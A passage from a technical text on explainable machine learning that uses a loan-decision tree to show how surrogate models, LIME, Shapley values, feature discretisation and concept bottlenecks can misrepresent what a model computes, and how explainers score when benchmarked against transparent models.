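Someone with both problems scores 1.1, someone with one scores 0.6, and someone with neither scores 0.1. If the surrogate refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more, its decisions match the tree's for all hundred applicants. D and H have only four combinations, so the surrogate also has perfect fidelity on decisions for every possible applicant.

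For one of the forty applicants with both problems, the surrogate's coefficients imply that clearing the debt would lower the refusal score by 0.5. In the tree, it would change nothing, because the default alone leads to a refusal. For the applicant at 42%, who has no default, clearing the debt would lower the tree's output from 1 to 0, but the surrogate again gives a drop of 0.5. The coefficient blends these two effects, so it is wrong for both applicants.

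Scorecards with different coefficients can match the same decisions. One that gives 1 point for a default and 3 for high debt, and refuses anyone with at least 1 point, also agrees with the tree on everyone. A reader would conclude from it that high debt matters three times as much as a default.

A stricter measure of fidelity, one that compares numerical outputs as well as decisions, would have revealed the error. The least-squares scores differ from the tree's outputs of 0 and 1 by 0.1 for eighty applicants and by 0.4 for the twenty with exactly one problem. Adding the term −DH and refitting gives the exact formula from earlier, D + H − DH. In that formula, clearing the debt of someone who also has a default leaves the output unchanged, as it does in the tree. So a surrogate that matches a model's numerical output on every input gets the effect of every change right, while one that matches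 only the decisions may not.

LIME would fit the linear model locally. Suppose it samples the four combinations of D and H equally often. It gives the applicant's own combination a weight of 1, a combination that differs in one feature a weight of 1/4, and one that differs in both a weight of 1/16. (This is the formula in step 3, with σ² at about 0.72.) The coefficients now depend on the applicant:

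| Surrogate | Coefficient of default | Coefficient of debt | Effect in the tree of changing default alone, debt alone | Decisions matched, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.5 | 0.5 | varies by applicant | 100 |
| Local, applicant at 42% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0, 1 | 90 |
| Local, applicant with both problems | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0, 0 | 60 |

The local surrogates estimate the true effects more accurately but match fewer of the decisions on the hundred applicants. The one in the last row would refuse every applicant if it were used globally. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, and the table shows how much the two can differ. A lender that picked the surrogate with the most matched decisions would get the one with the least accurate coefficients.

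A smaller σ would bring the local coefficients as close to the true effects as we like, and a very large one would return them to 0.5 and 0.5. The person running LIME chooses σ, and nothing in the tree determines it. The smallest neighbourhood is not always the most helpful, either. For the applicant with both problems, coefficients near zero correctly show that no single change would help, but they don't show that two changes together would.

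Real models behave the same way. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) applies LIME to a photograph that a neural network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. Two neighbouring patches of the image got the largest coefficients, about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the network still gave the label a probability of 77%. Uncovering the second raised this to 81%, a gain of 4 points rather than the 30 expected from its coefficient. As in the loan tree, either feature alone produces most of the effect, and a sum of separate effects can't represent that.

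### A model that is already linear

The loan tree is hard for a linear surrogate to approximate because the tree isn't linear. A fairer test would have LIME explain a linear model, the kind it fits. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, did this for a version of LIME for numerical tables and worked out the coefficients it approaches as the number of samples grows.

They show that if the model is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own weight for that feature. A feature with a weight of zero therefore gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. On this point LIME does better than observational Shapley values, which were nonzero for the number of credit cards in a model that used only debt. LIME avoids this mistake because it varies each feature independently of the others. A surrogate fitted to records of real people, in which debt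 and the number of credit cards are correlated, can still make it.

But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. With the width set to 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features have weights of the same size. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient.

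With the width set to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared, but x₁ kept a clearly non-zero one, so the width was not too small to be workable. The coefficient of x₂ disappeared because this version of LIME sorts values into ranges and compares the range containing the case with everything outside it. If the model's weighted average output is the same inside and outside, the coefficient is zero, however much the model depends on the feature. Garreau and von Luxburg know of no principled way to choose the width. They also show that the surrogate's prediction for the case it is meant to explain usually has an error that more samples won't remove.

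*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extended the analysis to LIME's default settings. Features that a model doesn't use still get zero, and certain widths can still cancel a coefficient. The paper also found artefacts that could mislead people when the model divides inputs into regions, as decision trees do. Its reason for studying simple models is persuasive. If a method can't explain a model that people already understand, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it on a deep network.

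A defender of LIME could fairly answer that these failures come from the settings, and that a careful user would try several widths. *bLIMEy* (2019), by Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, takes a similar position. It breaks surrogate methods into three interchangeable parts, the translation of features, the sampling and the fitted model, each of which can be chosen to suit the task. *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (2022), by Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, adds that such tools are diagnostic, and become explainers only when people understand their properties and how to interpret their outputs. An applicant who receives two coefficients in a letter cannot do that.

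### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, not only the surrogates discussed so far. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that reproduces most of what a black box does. If it were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box. Nobody would then need the original, which would have been interpretable all along and so not a genuine black box.

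She concludes from this that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that someone who can't tell which tenth is wrong can't trust any of it. The one-test surrogate for the loan tree has this fidelity, but a lender that owns both models can compare their decisions for each applicant and withhold the explanation from the ten for whom they differ. This comparison catches every wrong decision by the surrogate, but it doesn't reveal when the surrogate gives the wrong reason for a correct one.

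Rudin considers wrong reasons the more important problem, and her example is the accusation against COMPAS. The loan data could produce the same mistake if the fifty applicants with high debt all held at least five credit cards and none of the others did. The rule "refuse anyone with a default or at least five cards" would then match all hundred decisions, although the tree never uses the number of cards. Rudin suggests calling such models summaries of predictions, or trends. The name suits the least-squares surrogate, since 0.5 is a good summary of how refusals vary with debt among these applicants.

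The general argument is harder to assess, because it depends on what "completely faithful" means. If the explanation has to go through the same steps as the model, it is the model written out again, and Rudin's conclusion follows almost by definition. If it only has to give the same outputs, the conclusion doesn't follow, because different models can give the same output for every input, as the two loan trees do. The argument also covers only explanations that stand in for the whole model. It doesn't apply to the counterfactual "With debt at 39% you would have got the loan", which is entirely true but isn't meant to replace the model.

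When they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues similarly conceded that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Two later methods do produce exact copies of the model, in a sense.

### A forest rewritten as one tree

The trees in a random forest may each be readable, but their combined vote usually isn't. Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996 to train a single "born-again" tree on a forest's answers. The resulting tree only approximates the forest. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, instead look for the smallest single tree that makes the same decision as the forest for every possible input.

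This is possible because a forest contains a finite number of thresholds. Together they cut the space of inputs into boxes, and within a box every tree's vote is fixed, so the forest's decision is too. The algorithm finds the best tree for each region of boxes from the best trees for smaller regions. If the forest makes one decision throughout a region R, the region needs no test and has depth 0. Otherwise

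depth(R) = 1 + min over all cuts of R of max(depth of one side, depth of the other side)

Suppose the lender uses a forest of three tiny trees and follows the majority vote. One tree votes to refuse anyone with a default, one votes to refuse anyone with high debt, and one votes to refuse everybody. An applicant with either problem gets at least two votes for refusal, and an applicant with neither gets one. The forest therefore makes the same decisions as the loan tree. The loan tree is one of the smallest trees that match the forest's decisions exactly, and the equivalent tree that tests debt first is another.

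Anything true of the loan tree's outputs is also true of this forest's. "Debt at least 40%, so refuse" holds for every applicant, and so does the counterfactual at 39%. But statements about the loan tree's steps may not be true of the forest. The loan tree doesn't use the debt of the forty applicants with both problems, whereas one of the forest's three votes depends on it. The two smallest copies also start with different tests. In an example that Vidal and colleagues illustrate, the exact tree starts with a test that isn't at the root of any of the forest's trees. The copy preserves only the forest's decision, not whether the vote was three to nothing or two to one.

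The price of exactness is often size. Vidal and colleagues copied forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six datasets. These are the average numbers of leaves:

| Dataset | Forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| FICO credit risk | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
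| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |

On three datasets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves is smaller than the forest, so an exact and fairly readable explanation exists. But nobody could read the breast cancer tree, and these forests are very small by ordinary standards.

Finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, and so is just checking that a given tree is exact. A faster version of the algorithm still guarantees an exact tree, but not the smallest one. It took 0.28 seconds on average and produced trees with about 20% more leaves.

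The last column of the table shows pruned trees, which are smaller but no longer exact. Pruning removes every test that sends all its training cases to one side, because such tests affect only inputs absent from the data. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree can disagree with the forest, so it is again an ordinary surrogate, though a very good one.

Later work has kept running into the same trade-off. *PACE* (2026) notes that trees trained on sampled answers can be compact but aren't guaranteed to be faithful, while an exact tree may stay very large. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) works on boosted ensembles, which add up the scores of many trees. It removes superfluous trees and reweights the others, with a certificate that no prediction changes on any input, but people still have to read several trees at once. *PINE* (2026) requires the pruned ensemble to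 agree with the original only on inputs that resemble real data, which allows more compression. A lender could rely on such a copy for ordinary applicants, but would have to run the original on any counterfactual that describes an unusual applicant.

### An exact copy of a small neighbourhood

Building a born-again tree requires access to the forest's thresholds. LIMEtree, the method that Sokol and Flach tried on photographs, gets exact results using only queries to the model, though over a much smaller range of inputs. It replaces LIME's linear model with a regression tree and represents each altered copy of a case as a set of on/off switches. For an image, each switch shows one patch or covers it with a fixed colour.

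LIMEtree corrects the tree after fitting it. Many combinations of switches can end in the same leaf, so for each leaf the method picks the combination that alters the original case least, runs the black box on it, and replaces the leaf's prediction with the black box's output. Sokol and Flach show that explanations built from these representative cases have perfect fidelity, provided that the translation between combinations of switches and altered cases is one-to-one. Covering patches with a fixed colour meets this condition, but sorting debts into bands doesn't, because many debts fall in the same band.

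The guarantee covers only one case per leaf. Take the loan applicant with both problems, and suppose one switch clears the default and the other sets debt to 30% of income. Suppose also that LIMEtree fits a surrogate whose only test is on the debt switch. The representative case for reduced debt still has the default, so the loan tree refuses it, and the leaf correctly records a refusal. But the leaf also contains the case where the default is cleared too, which the loan tree would approve. "With debt at 30% you would still be refused" is therefore true of this applicant while the default remains, but not of every case in the leaf.

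A surrogate tree that matches the black box on every combination of d switches needs up to 2ᵈ leaves, one for each combination. For a photograph cut into eight patches, that is up to 256 leaves. Sokol and Flach describe a tree this complete as extreme overfitting. Overfitting is the aim here, because the tree has to reproduce the black box's outputs rather than generalise from them. For smaller trees, they recommend answering other what-if questions by running the black box itself.

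A complete LIMEtree is therefore a table of the black box's outputs, arranged as a tree. Each entry can be checked by running the model, which is the test that Kim and colleagues used for tools they called inherently faithful. But the table covers only the switched versions of one case. The four-leaf tree for the applicant above includes the output for debt at 30% but not at 39%.

### Is an exact copy still exogenous?

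By Sokol and Vogt's definition, a surrogate's explanation is exogenous, since surrogates are their own example of an exogenous source. LIMEtree for images is exogenous in a second way, because it also replaces pixels with patches. Yet its complete version is guaranteed to match the model it explains on every input it covers, and a born-again tree is guaranteed to match the forest's decision on every possible input. The definition allows this, since exogenous insights don't have to be false. Sokol had worked on LIMEtree three years earlier and knew that a surrogate could have perfect fidelity under certain conditions.

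Anyone who wants explanations to be truthful about computation has to treat a born-again tree as a separate model from the forest it copies, and its branches as exogenous. Vidal and colleagues call the tree a new representation of the same classifier, and they are right if a model is simply a function from inputs to decisions. A branch of the tree would then be endogenous to the forest, which would save the neat division. But by that definition the two loan trees would also be one model, with two different orders of tests, and "the tree tested your default first" would be neither true nor false of it.

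On either view, whether the explanation is true about outputs depends on the proof that copy and original agree, and where the information came from adds nothing to that proof. Rudin's argument for using interpretable models also holds up better than her claim that explanations must be wrong. The exact copy is correct about every decision the forest makes, but if it is small enough to read, the lender has little reason to keep the forest. The lender could use the copy to make its decisions instead, and the sentence "we refused you at the default test, without using your debt" would then be true of the computation as well. If the lender deploys the pruned tree, it is adopting a slightly different model, and some applicants may get a different answer.

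## What goes wrong when the explanation uses different features from the model?

The debt bands in the first section were exogenous even though no second model was involved. They restated a branch of the loan tree in different features, and this change alone made them wrong for some applicants.

Some translation is often unavoidable. A network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values, and a list of those would explain nothing to anybody. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, study the most common kind of interpretable representation, a row of on/off switches. Each switch stands for something people can recognise in the case being explained. The original case has every switch on, and an explainer such as LIME turns some of them off to see how the model's output changes. What "off" means depends on the data:

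| Data | What a switch stands for | What "off" means | Do the switches fix one definite case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | a word or group of words | the word disappears | yes |
| Image | a patch of the picture | a plain colour covers the patch | yes, for a fixed choice of colours |
| Table | a feature being in the same range as in this case | the feature takes a value from some other range | no |

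Text is the easiest type of data to handle, because most text classifiers accept a sentence with a word missing. The simplest version gives every word its own on/off switch and ignores word order, so "not" and "good" count separately in "not good". Sokol and Flach suggest switches for groups of neighbouring words as well.

### Two steps for a table, and what each one loses

Even when people can read a table's features without translation, they may find "high sugar content" more natural than "70 g of sugar per 100 g". For this reason, explainers often replace numbers with ranges, a step called discretisation. A second step, binarisation, records only whether each range is the same as in the case being explained (1) or not (0).

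Suppose an explainer sorts debt into three ranges: below 30% of income, 30% to 45%, and over 45%. It is explaining the refusal of the applicant with no default and debt at 42%. For people with no default, the two steps give:

| Debt | Loan tree's decision | After discretisation | After binarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | approve | below 30% | 0 |
| 35% | approve | 30% to 45% | 1 |
| 42% | refuse | 30% to 45% | 1 |
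| 60% | refuse | over 45% | 0 |

Discretisation puts debts of 35% and 42% in the same bin, but the tree's cut is at 40%. The explanation "Debt between 30% and 45% counted towards refusal" is therefore false for someone at 35%. Binarisation then gives 20% and 60% the same code, although the tree approves at 20% and refuses at 60%. After both steps, each code covers both approvals and refusals.

### A translation that can't be reversed

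A translation is one-to-one if every case has its own code and every code leads back to exactly one case. Sokol and colleagues argue that the representation should be one-to-one, because otherwise it adds needless randomness to the explanation.

For tables, LIME chooses the on/off codes first and then has to turn them into data, because the model takes an actual number for debt. If the switch is on, LIME draws a random value from a bell curve fitted to the training data in the applicant's range. If the switch is off, it must first pick one of the other ranges at random. Two draws for "on" might give 36%, which the loan tree approves, and 43%, which it refuses, so two runs for the same applicant can produce different coefficients. Other researchers had already reported that LIME's explanations were unstable, and Sokol and colleagues traced part of the instability to this random sampling.

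Their solution is to reverse the order. The explainer draws the debts first, runs the model on them, and then works out the codes, so it never has to translate a code back into a number. It must draw debts near the applicant's, and the draw is still random unless someone fixes the seed. This makes the explanation steadier but no truer to the model, because the code for "30% to 45%" still covers both decisions.

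### What least squares does with the ranges

Sokol and Flach worked out the coefficients that ordinary least squares gives on such switches. With two switches and no constant term, the coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ solve

θ₁ + θ₂ × w₁₁/(w₁₁ + w₁₀) = average output where switch 1 is on

θ₁ × w₁₁/(w₁₁ + w₀₁) + θ₂ = average output where switch 2 is on

Here w₁₁ is the number of samples with both switches on, w₁₀ the number with only the first on, and w₀₁ the number with only the second on. With a constant term, the formula also includes the average output over all samples and the share of samples with each switch on.

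Only the boundaries around the case being explained affect these equations. If the explainer splits the range over 45% at 60%, the switches and coefficients stay the same. Sokol and Flach conclude that using more than three ranges per feature (one around the case, one below and one above) has no clear benefit with this kind of binarisation.

The number of samples in each cell matters a great deal, however. With a single switch and a constant, the coefficient is the average output with the switch on minus the average with it off. Take 30 sampled applicants with no default and debts spread evenly from 30% to 45%. The tree refuses the 10 whose debt is at least 40%, so the refusal rate inside the range is 33%. The rate outside depends on whom the explainer happens to sample:

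| Samples outside the range | Refusal rate inside | Refusal rate outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 below 30%, 20 over 45% | 33% | 50% | −0.17 |
| 36 below 30%, 4 over 45% | 33% | 10% | +0.23 |

The first coefficient indicates that the applicant's debt range counted against refusal, and the second indicates that it counted towards refusal, although the tree, the applicant and the ranges are the same in both rows.

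Sokol and Flach point out that someone could use this to manipulate an explanation. In their example, one set of ranges is drawn without regard to the model's predictions, and another follows them closely. After six data points are added to the second set, both sets give the same two proportions in the equations, 1/2 and 1/3. If the average predictions match too, the poor ranges produce the same explanation as the good ones.

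### Ranges learned from the model's predictions

Their remedy is to choose ranges within which the model's predictions are as uniform as possible. For a model that outputs classes, they measure uniformity with Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is a class's share of the predictions in the range. The range from 30% to 45% in the example above has an impurity of 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.44. The ranges "below 40%" and "at least 40%" would both have an impurity of zero.

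Decision trees are trained to find such cuts, so Sokol and Flach fit one to the model's predictions and use its leaves as the ranges. They compared this with quartiles, LIME's usual choice, on four public datasets. On house prices, a tree with 80 leaves gave more uniform cells than quartile ranges that used 441 cells, and on diabetes data 224 leaves beat 428 cells. The comparison favours the trees because they are trained on the measure used to score them, and they were scored on the data they had been fitted to. The experiment also used the true labels in place of a black box's predictions. The result is still useful because the trees needed far fewer cells.

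*Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (2020) describes a related method, SAFE, which uses a black box's responses to turn the original variables into readable on/off features and then trains a transparent model on them. If that model makes the decisions, an explanation in terms of the new features is endogenous.

The loan tree already contains the debt threshold, so nobody has to learn the ranges. A lender could replace every debt figure with "below 40%" or "at least 40%" and still describe every decision exactly. This translation isn't one-to-one, but it merges only debts that the tree treats alike. Using different features risks making an explanation untruthful when they merge cases that the model treats differently.

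### Ranges and Shapley values

Grouping a feature's values into ranges can also change its Shapley value while the model stays the same. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained an income prediction for one person in American census data. Age had the largest Shapley value, at 0.99. They then sorted ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range. With the same classifier and explainer, the Shapley value for age fell to 0.37 and its rank fell from first to fifth. Merging racial categories could bring the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a lender could use such ordinary-looking choices to hide its reliance on a protected feature.

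To see why, suppose the explainer for the loan tree replaces every debt between 30% and 45% with the midpoint, 37.5%. The tree approves an applicant with no default and debt at 37.5%, so the Shapley values for the applicant at 42% would now explain an approval. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) proves that this holds generally for KernelSHAP, a standard program for estimating Shapley values. Grouping a feature into ranges before passing it to a fixed model gives exactly the same values as explaining the original model for an altered person, against an altered comparison group. The values accurately explain the model's output for that altered person, rather than for the real applicant.

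Patel also measured the size of the effect. He trained a random forest on census data, replaced ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten ranges, and explained the predictions for 120 people with each set of ranges. With three ranges of equal width, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29. Replacing the ages typically changed the Shapley value for age 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning the program with a different random seed. Yet at most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, so checking only the predictions would have missed most of the effect.

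The ranking of features hardly changed. Age's median shift was 1.5 places with the coarsest ranges and zero in the other five conditions. Hwang and colleagues, however, found that age often fell by three to five places when it had been the most important feature. They used different data and a different type of model, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than its random variation in only two of Patel's six conditions, partly because LIME varies more from run to run.

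### Covering part of a picture

The switches for an image are one-to-one, so they avoid the random draws. But an image classifier can't accept a picture with a hole in it, so the explainer has to replace a missing patch with something, and the model may respond to the replacement too.

LIME covers each patch with the patch's own average colour. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, an earlier version of the same work, Sokol and Flach (2020) tested this on a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they covered every patch but one, the probability was still 77% with average colours, but 9% with black. The average colours formed a blurred mosaic of the dog, with many of its outlines intact, which the network could still use. Someone who saw only the 77% result might wrongly conclude that the visible patch was almost enough by itself.

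The LIMEtree example in the previous section had the same two probabilities. If LIMEtree also used average colours there, some of the 77% may have come from the covered patches.

The published version reports slightly different figures for the photograph (84% originally, 78% with average colours and 15% with black) and adds a test with a different random colour for each patch, which gave 56%. Sokol and Flach also covered random patches in many photographs, with eleven colouring schemes. Average colours hid the least information, and the other schemes performed about equally well. The gap between average colours and the rest widened as the patches got smaller, because a small patch tends to be nearly uniform already.

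They also question a well-known result in which LIME appeared to show that a classifier told wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. LIME covers a patch of the image with the patch's average colour, which for snow is off-white, so the covered patch still looks like snow. This is a fair criticism of the method, but the flaw should make LIME understate the influence of snow, and LIME still found a strong influence.

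Black isn't neutral either, because it may count as evidence for some classes, just as blue may suggest sky or water. White would be a poor cover for snow. As with the baseline for a scorecard, an explanation of this kind is complete only if it states what the original was compared with.

### True in terms that nobody can read

The opposite problem arises when an explanation uses the model's own features but they mean nothing to people. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a sparse linear model trained on complex embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model computes from the raw data. A lender with such a model could truthfully tell an applicant, "Component 17 added 0.8 to your score, and component 203 took off 0.3." This explanation is endogenous and describes the computation exactly, but the applicant learns nothing about why the lender refused the loan.

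Features with ordinary names can also confuse users. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who screen reports of child abuse. A linear model with more than 400 features gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. People had chosen the features by hand and described them in plain language, but one entry still read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the type of model or explanation.

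The same team found that different users wanted different kinds of features. Surgeons found some features that summarised a patient's measurements harder to interpret than the original signals. Security analysts preferred the raw logs, and people running online courses found broad concepts such as "participation" most useful. Zytek and colleagues therefore want software to undo the transformations that prepare data for a model before presenting an explanation. *Pyreal* (2023) describes a system that does this, in which each data transformation can be paired with another that reverses its effect on the explanation.

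How well a rule translates into different features depends on the transformation between them. Suppose a lender's model uses a standardised debt figure, z = (debt − 30)/10, and refuses a loan if z is at least 1. This rule translates exactly into "debt at least 40%" because the transformation is one-to-one.

Categories are harder to explain because models often store each one as several yes-or-no columns. A non-smoker, for example, has 0 under "smoker: yes" and 1 under "smoker: no", and an explanation may attribute part of the prediction to each. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a case study on estimating poverty, recommends adding up the effects of all the columns that come from one original feature. In a linear model, this sum is exactly that feature's contribution.

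The sum of the Shapley values of a feature's columns can differ from the value the feature would get as a single unit. Suppose a score uses three columns, two derived from debt and one from default, and the value function is 1 when all three are known and 0 otherwise. Each column gets 1/3, so debt gets 2/3. If the two debt columns count as one feature, debt and default get 1/2 each. Both results follow from the formula, so the explanation has to specify which grouping it uses.

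Some features can't be traced back to a single original feature. Debt as a share of income, for example, is readable but is engineered from two. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 21,000 is at 42%, and could get to 39% by repaying 1,500 or by earning about 3,850 more. The counterfactual "With debt at 39% of income you would have got the loan" is true in both cases, but the applicant needs to know that there are two ways to get there. A component of an embedding may combine hundreds of inputs, and a list of them all would be no easier to read than the component's number.

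### Concepts added after training

Another approach is to put readable features inside the model. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for named concepts, such as "red" or "striped", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The second step is often a sparse linear model, which is easy to read. A post-hoc concept bottleneck avoids training everything from scratch. It keeps an existing network fixed, learns a projection from the network's internal activations to concept scores, and trains a new final step on those scores. The explanation then describes this new model, whose predictions may differ from the original network's.

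The explanation "The score for 'striped' was high, and that favoured this class" can be exactly true of the final step even if the score has nothing to do with stripes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls a projection faithful if it predicts the true concepts with the least possible error on the pictures the model is meant for. Unlike the earlier senses of faithfulness, which compare an explanation with a model, this one compares a score with what is in the picture.

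Accuracy on the final task is very little evidence that the learned concepts are meaningful. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with random projections, whose scores are arbitrary mixtures of the activations. With enough projections, the final step classified pictures nearly as well as models with the same number of meaningful concepts. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, m or more random mixtures normally contain enough information to recover them, much like solving simultaneous equations. The final step can then reproduce the original network's decision without using any concept.

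The team tested the concept scores directly on artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They tried both the learned final step and the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, such as "red, striped and square means a red striped square". A model should do well with the correct rule if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| How the projection learned its concepts | Concepts correct | Classes correct, learned final step | Classes correct, correct rule |
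|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different pictures, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Pictures from the task, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Pictures from the task, labels from the model CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Pictures from the task, labels from the model Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned final step hid every failure. With 36 classes, guessing is right about 3% of the time, so the concept names in the last row were almost useless for identifying the objects. The 85% in that row looks much better, probably because most concepts are absent from most pictures, so a labeller that rarely detects anything is usually right.

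The second row shows the effect of learning a concept from unsuitable examples. Stripes in an abstract pattern may produce different activations from stripes on a small square. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that they could predict this problem by training a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. The more easily the classifier separated them, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. This check needs no concept labels for the new task.

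The last three rows show that the pattern of labelling errors matters more than their number. Let c̃(x) be the label a picture x received, c*(x) the true label, and f(x) the network's activations. For the family of projections they analyse, training on the wrong labels still gives a faithful projection if

E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) f(x)] = 0

which means that the errors, averaged over the pictures, have no systematic relation to the activations. Random mistakes satisfy this approximately and cancel out. A labeller that marks "boat" whenever it detects water makes mistakes that follow the activations for water, so the projection learns to score water under the name "boat". Testing the condition requires true concept labels, which are usually what a developer lacks.

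The result for Grounding DINO may be unusually bad, since that model learned from natural photographs and had to label geometric shapes on a white background. But concepts can be unreliable in real pictures too. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of extracting concepts from images of the retina. One located the concepts better, while the other gave more faithful explanations for blood vessels, so checking one concept or method would not have shown whether the others were reliable.

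## How far off are explainers when the right answer is known?

Schmalwasser and colleagues could tell which concept scores were wrong because they knew the shape, colour and texture of every object in their artificial pictures. A transparent model allows a similar check on explanations, because its own points, curves or tests can serve as an answer key. A researcher runs LIME, SHAP or another general-purpose explainer on the model as if it were a black box, then compares the result with what the model contains. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, states the premise that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

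Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) applied this design to heart-attack screening in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained an Explainable Boosting Machine, the type of GAM described earlier, on answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey to estimate whether a person has ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. The model's terms give each feature's exact importance over the whole survey, and the team checked how well the explainers recovered the resulting ranking.

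They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Take every pair of features, and see whether both rankings put the same one first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Explainer | Model it explained | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
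|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | the glass-box model | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | the glass-box model | 0.870 | 93.5% |
| LIME, at every sample size | the glass-box model | about 0.63 | 81% |
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | XGBoost, an ensemble of trees | 0.884 | 94% |

The study's main set of 37 features makes 666 pairs. With that many, LIME would get about 125 of them the wrong way round.

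The second measure, the Jaccard index, compares the ten features an explainer ranks highest with the true top ten. It divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. LIME's index was 0.45, which means it found about six of the true top ten. Two lists of ten that share six features contain 14 different ones, and 6/14 is 0.43. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that LIME misidentified roughly half, which slightly overstates the error.

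The last row of the table is hard to interpret because XGBoost is a different model and may really rank the features differently. Running KernelSHAP and LIME on the glass-box model itself rules out a difference between models as the reason for any mismatch.

KernelSHAP's score may have risen because the team averaged explanations from more people. The "samples" are probably those people, since TreeSHAP also has a sample size here and doesn't rely on random perturbations. A ranking based on 25 people would be unreliable even if all 25 explanations were exact, because a condition that matters a great deal for a few people might not occur among them. LIME's result is more worrying, since its score didn't improve with more samples. Neither result shows how wrong an individual explanation is, because an explainer could overstate a feature for some people, understate it for others, and still rank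 it correctly overall.

### Putting both answers on the same scale

An explanation with no error can still score badly if its values are measured from a different baseline than the model's. On the second lender's scorecard, the applicant with debt at 42% of income gets 0 points for default, 2 for debt and 1 for the job. The exact Shapley values are these points minus each feature's average (1.5, 1 and 0.2), which gives −1.5, 1 and 0.8. Ranked by size, ignoring sign, debt is first and default last on the scorecard, but default is first among the Shapley values. Two of the three pairs are in the opposite order, so tau is −0.33. Adding the averages back to the Shapley values recovers the original points and raises tau to 1.

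*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) makes this correction for SHAP and a different one for LIME. Before fitting its surrogate, LIME rescales each feature to z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation. The surrogate's coefficient θ is therefore the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature, and the feature's contribution in the original units is θx/σ.

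Take the earlier linear model, with a weight of 0.05 and a mean debt of 30%, and suppose the standard deviation is 10 points. For the applicant at 42%, four numbers are all correct:

| Number | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The model's coefficient | | 0.05 |
| LIME's coefficient | 0.05 × 10 | 0.5 |
| The Shapley value | 0.05 × (42 − 30) | 0.6 |
| The contribution to the score | 0.05 × 42 | 2.1 |

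Carmichael and Scheirer object to two earlier studies that treated a linear model's raw coefficients as the correct explanation. Measured against those coefficients, LIME and SHAP would both be off by a factor of ten or more here.

Interactions are harder to align, because a model may have a term for two features together while the explainer gives each feature its own number. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm, MatchEffects, deals with this in three steps:

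1. List the model's terms on one side and the explainer's on the other.
2. Link any two terms, one from each side, that share a feature.
3. Within each group of linked terms, compare the sum of the model's contributions with the sum of the explainer's. If both sides of a group contain exactly the same terms, compare them one by one.

Suppose a lender stores the loan tree as D + H − DH. Because the DH term links the other two, the algorithm compares only the totals. For the applicant at 42%, the Shapley values of −0.05 and 0.45 and the average of 0.6 add up to the correct total of 1. An explainer that gave 0.4 to the clean record and nothing to debt would also pass, because its total is 1 too.

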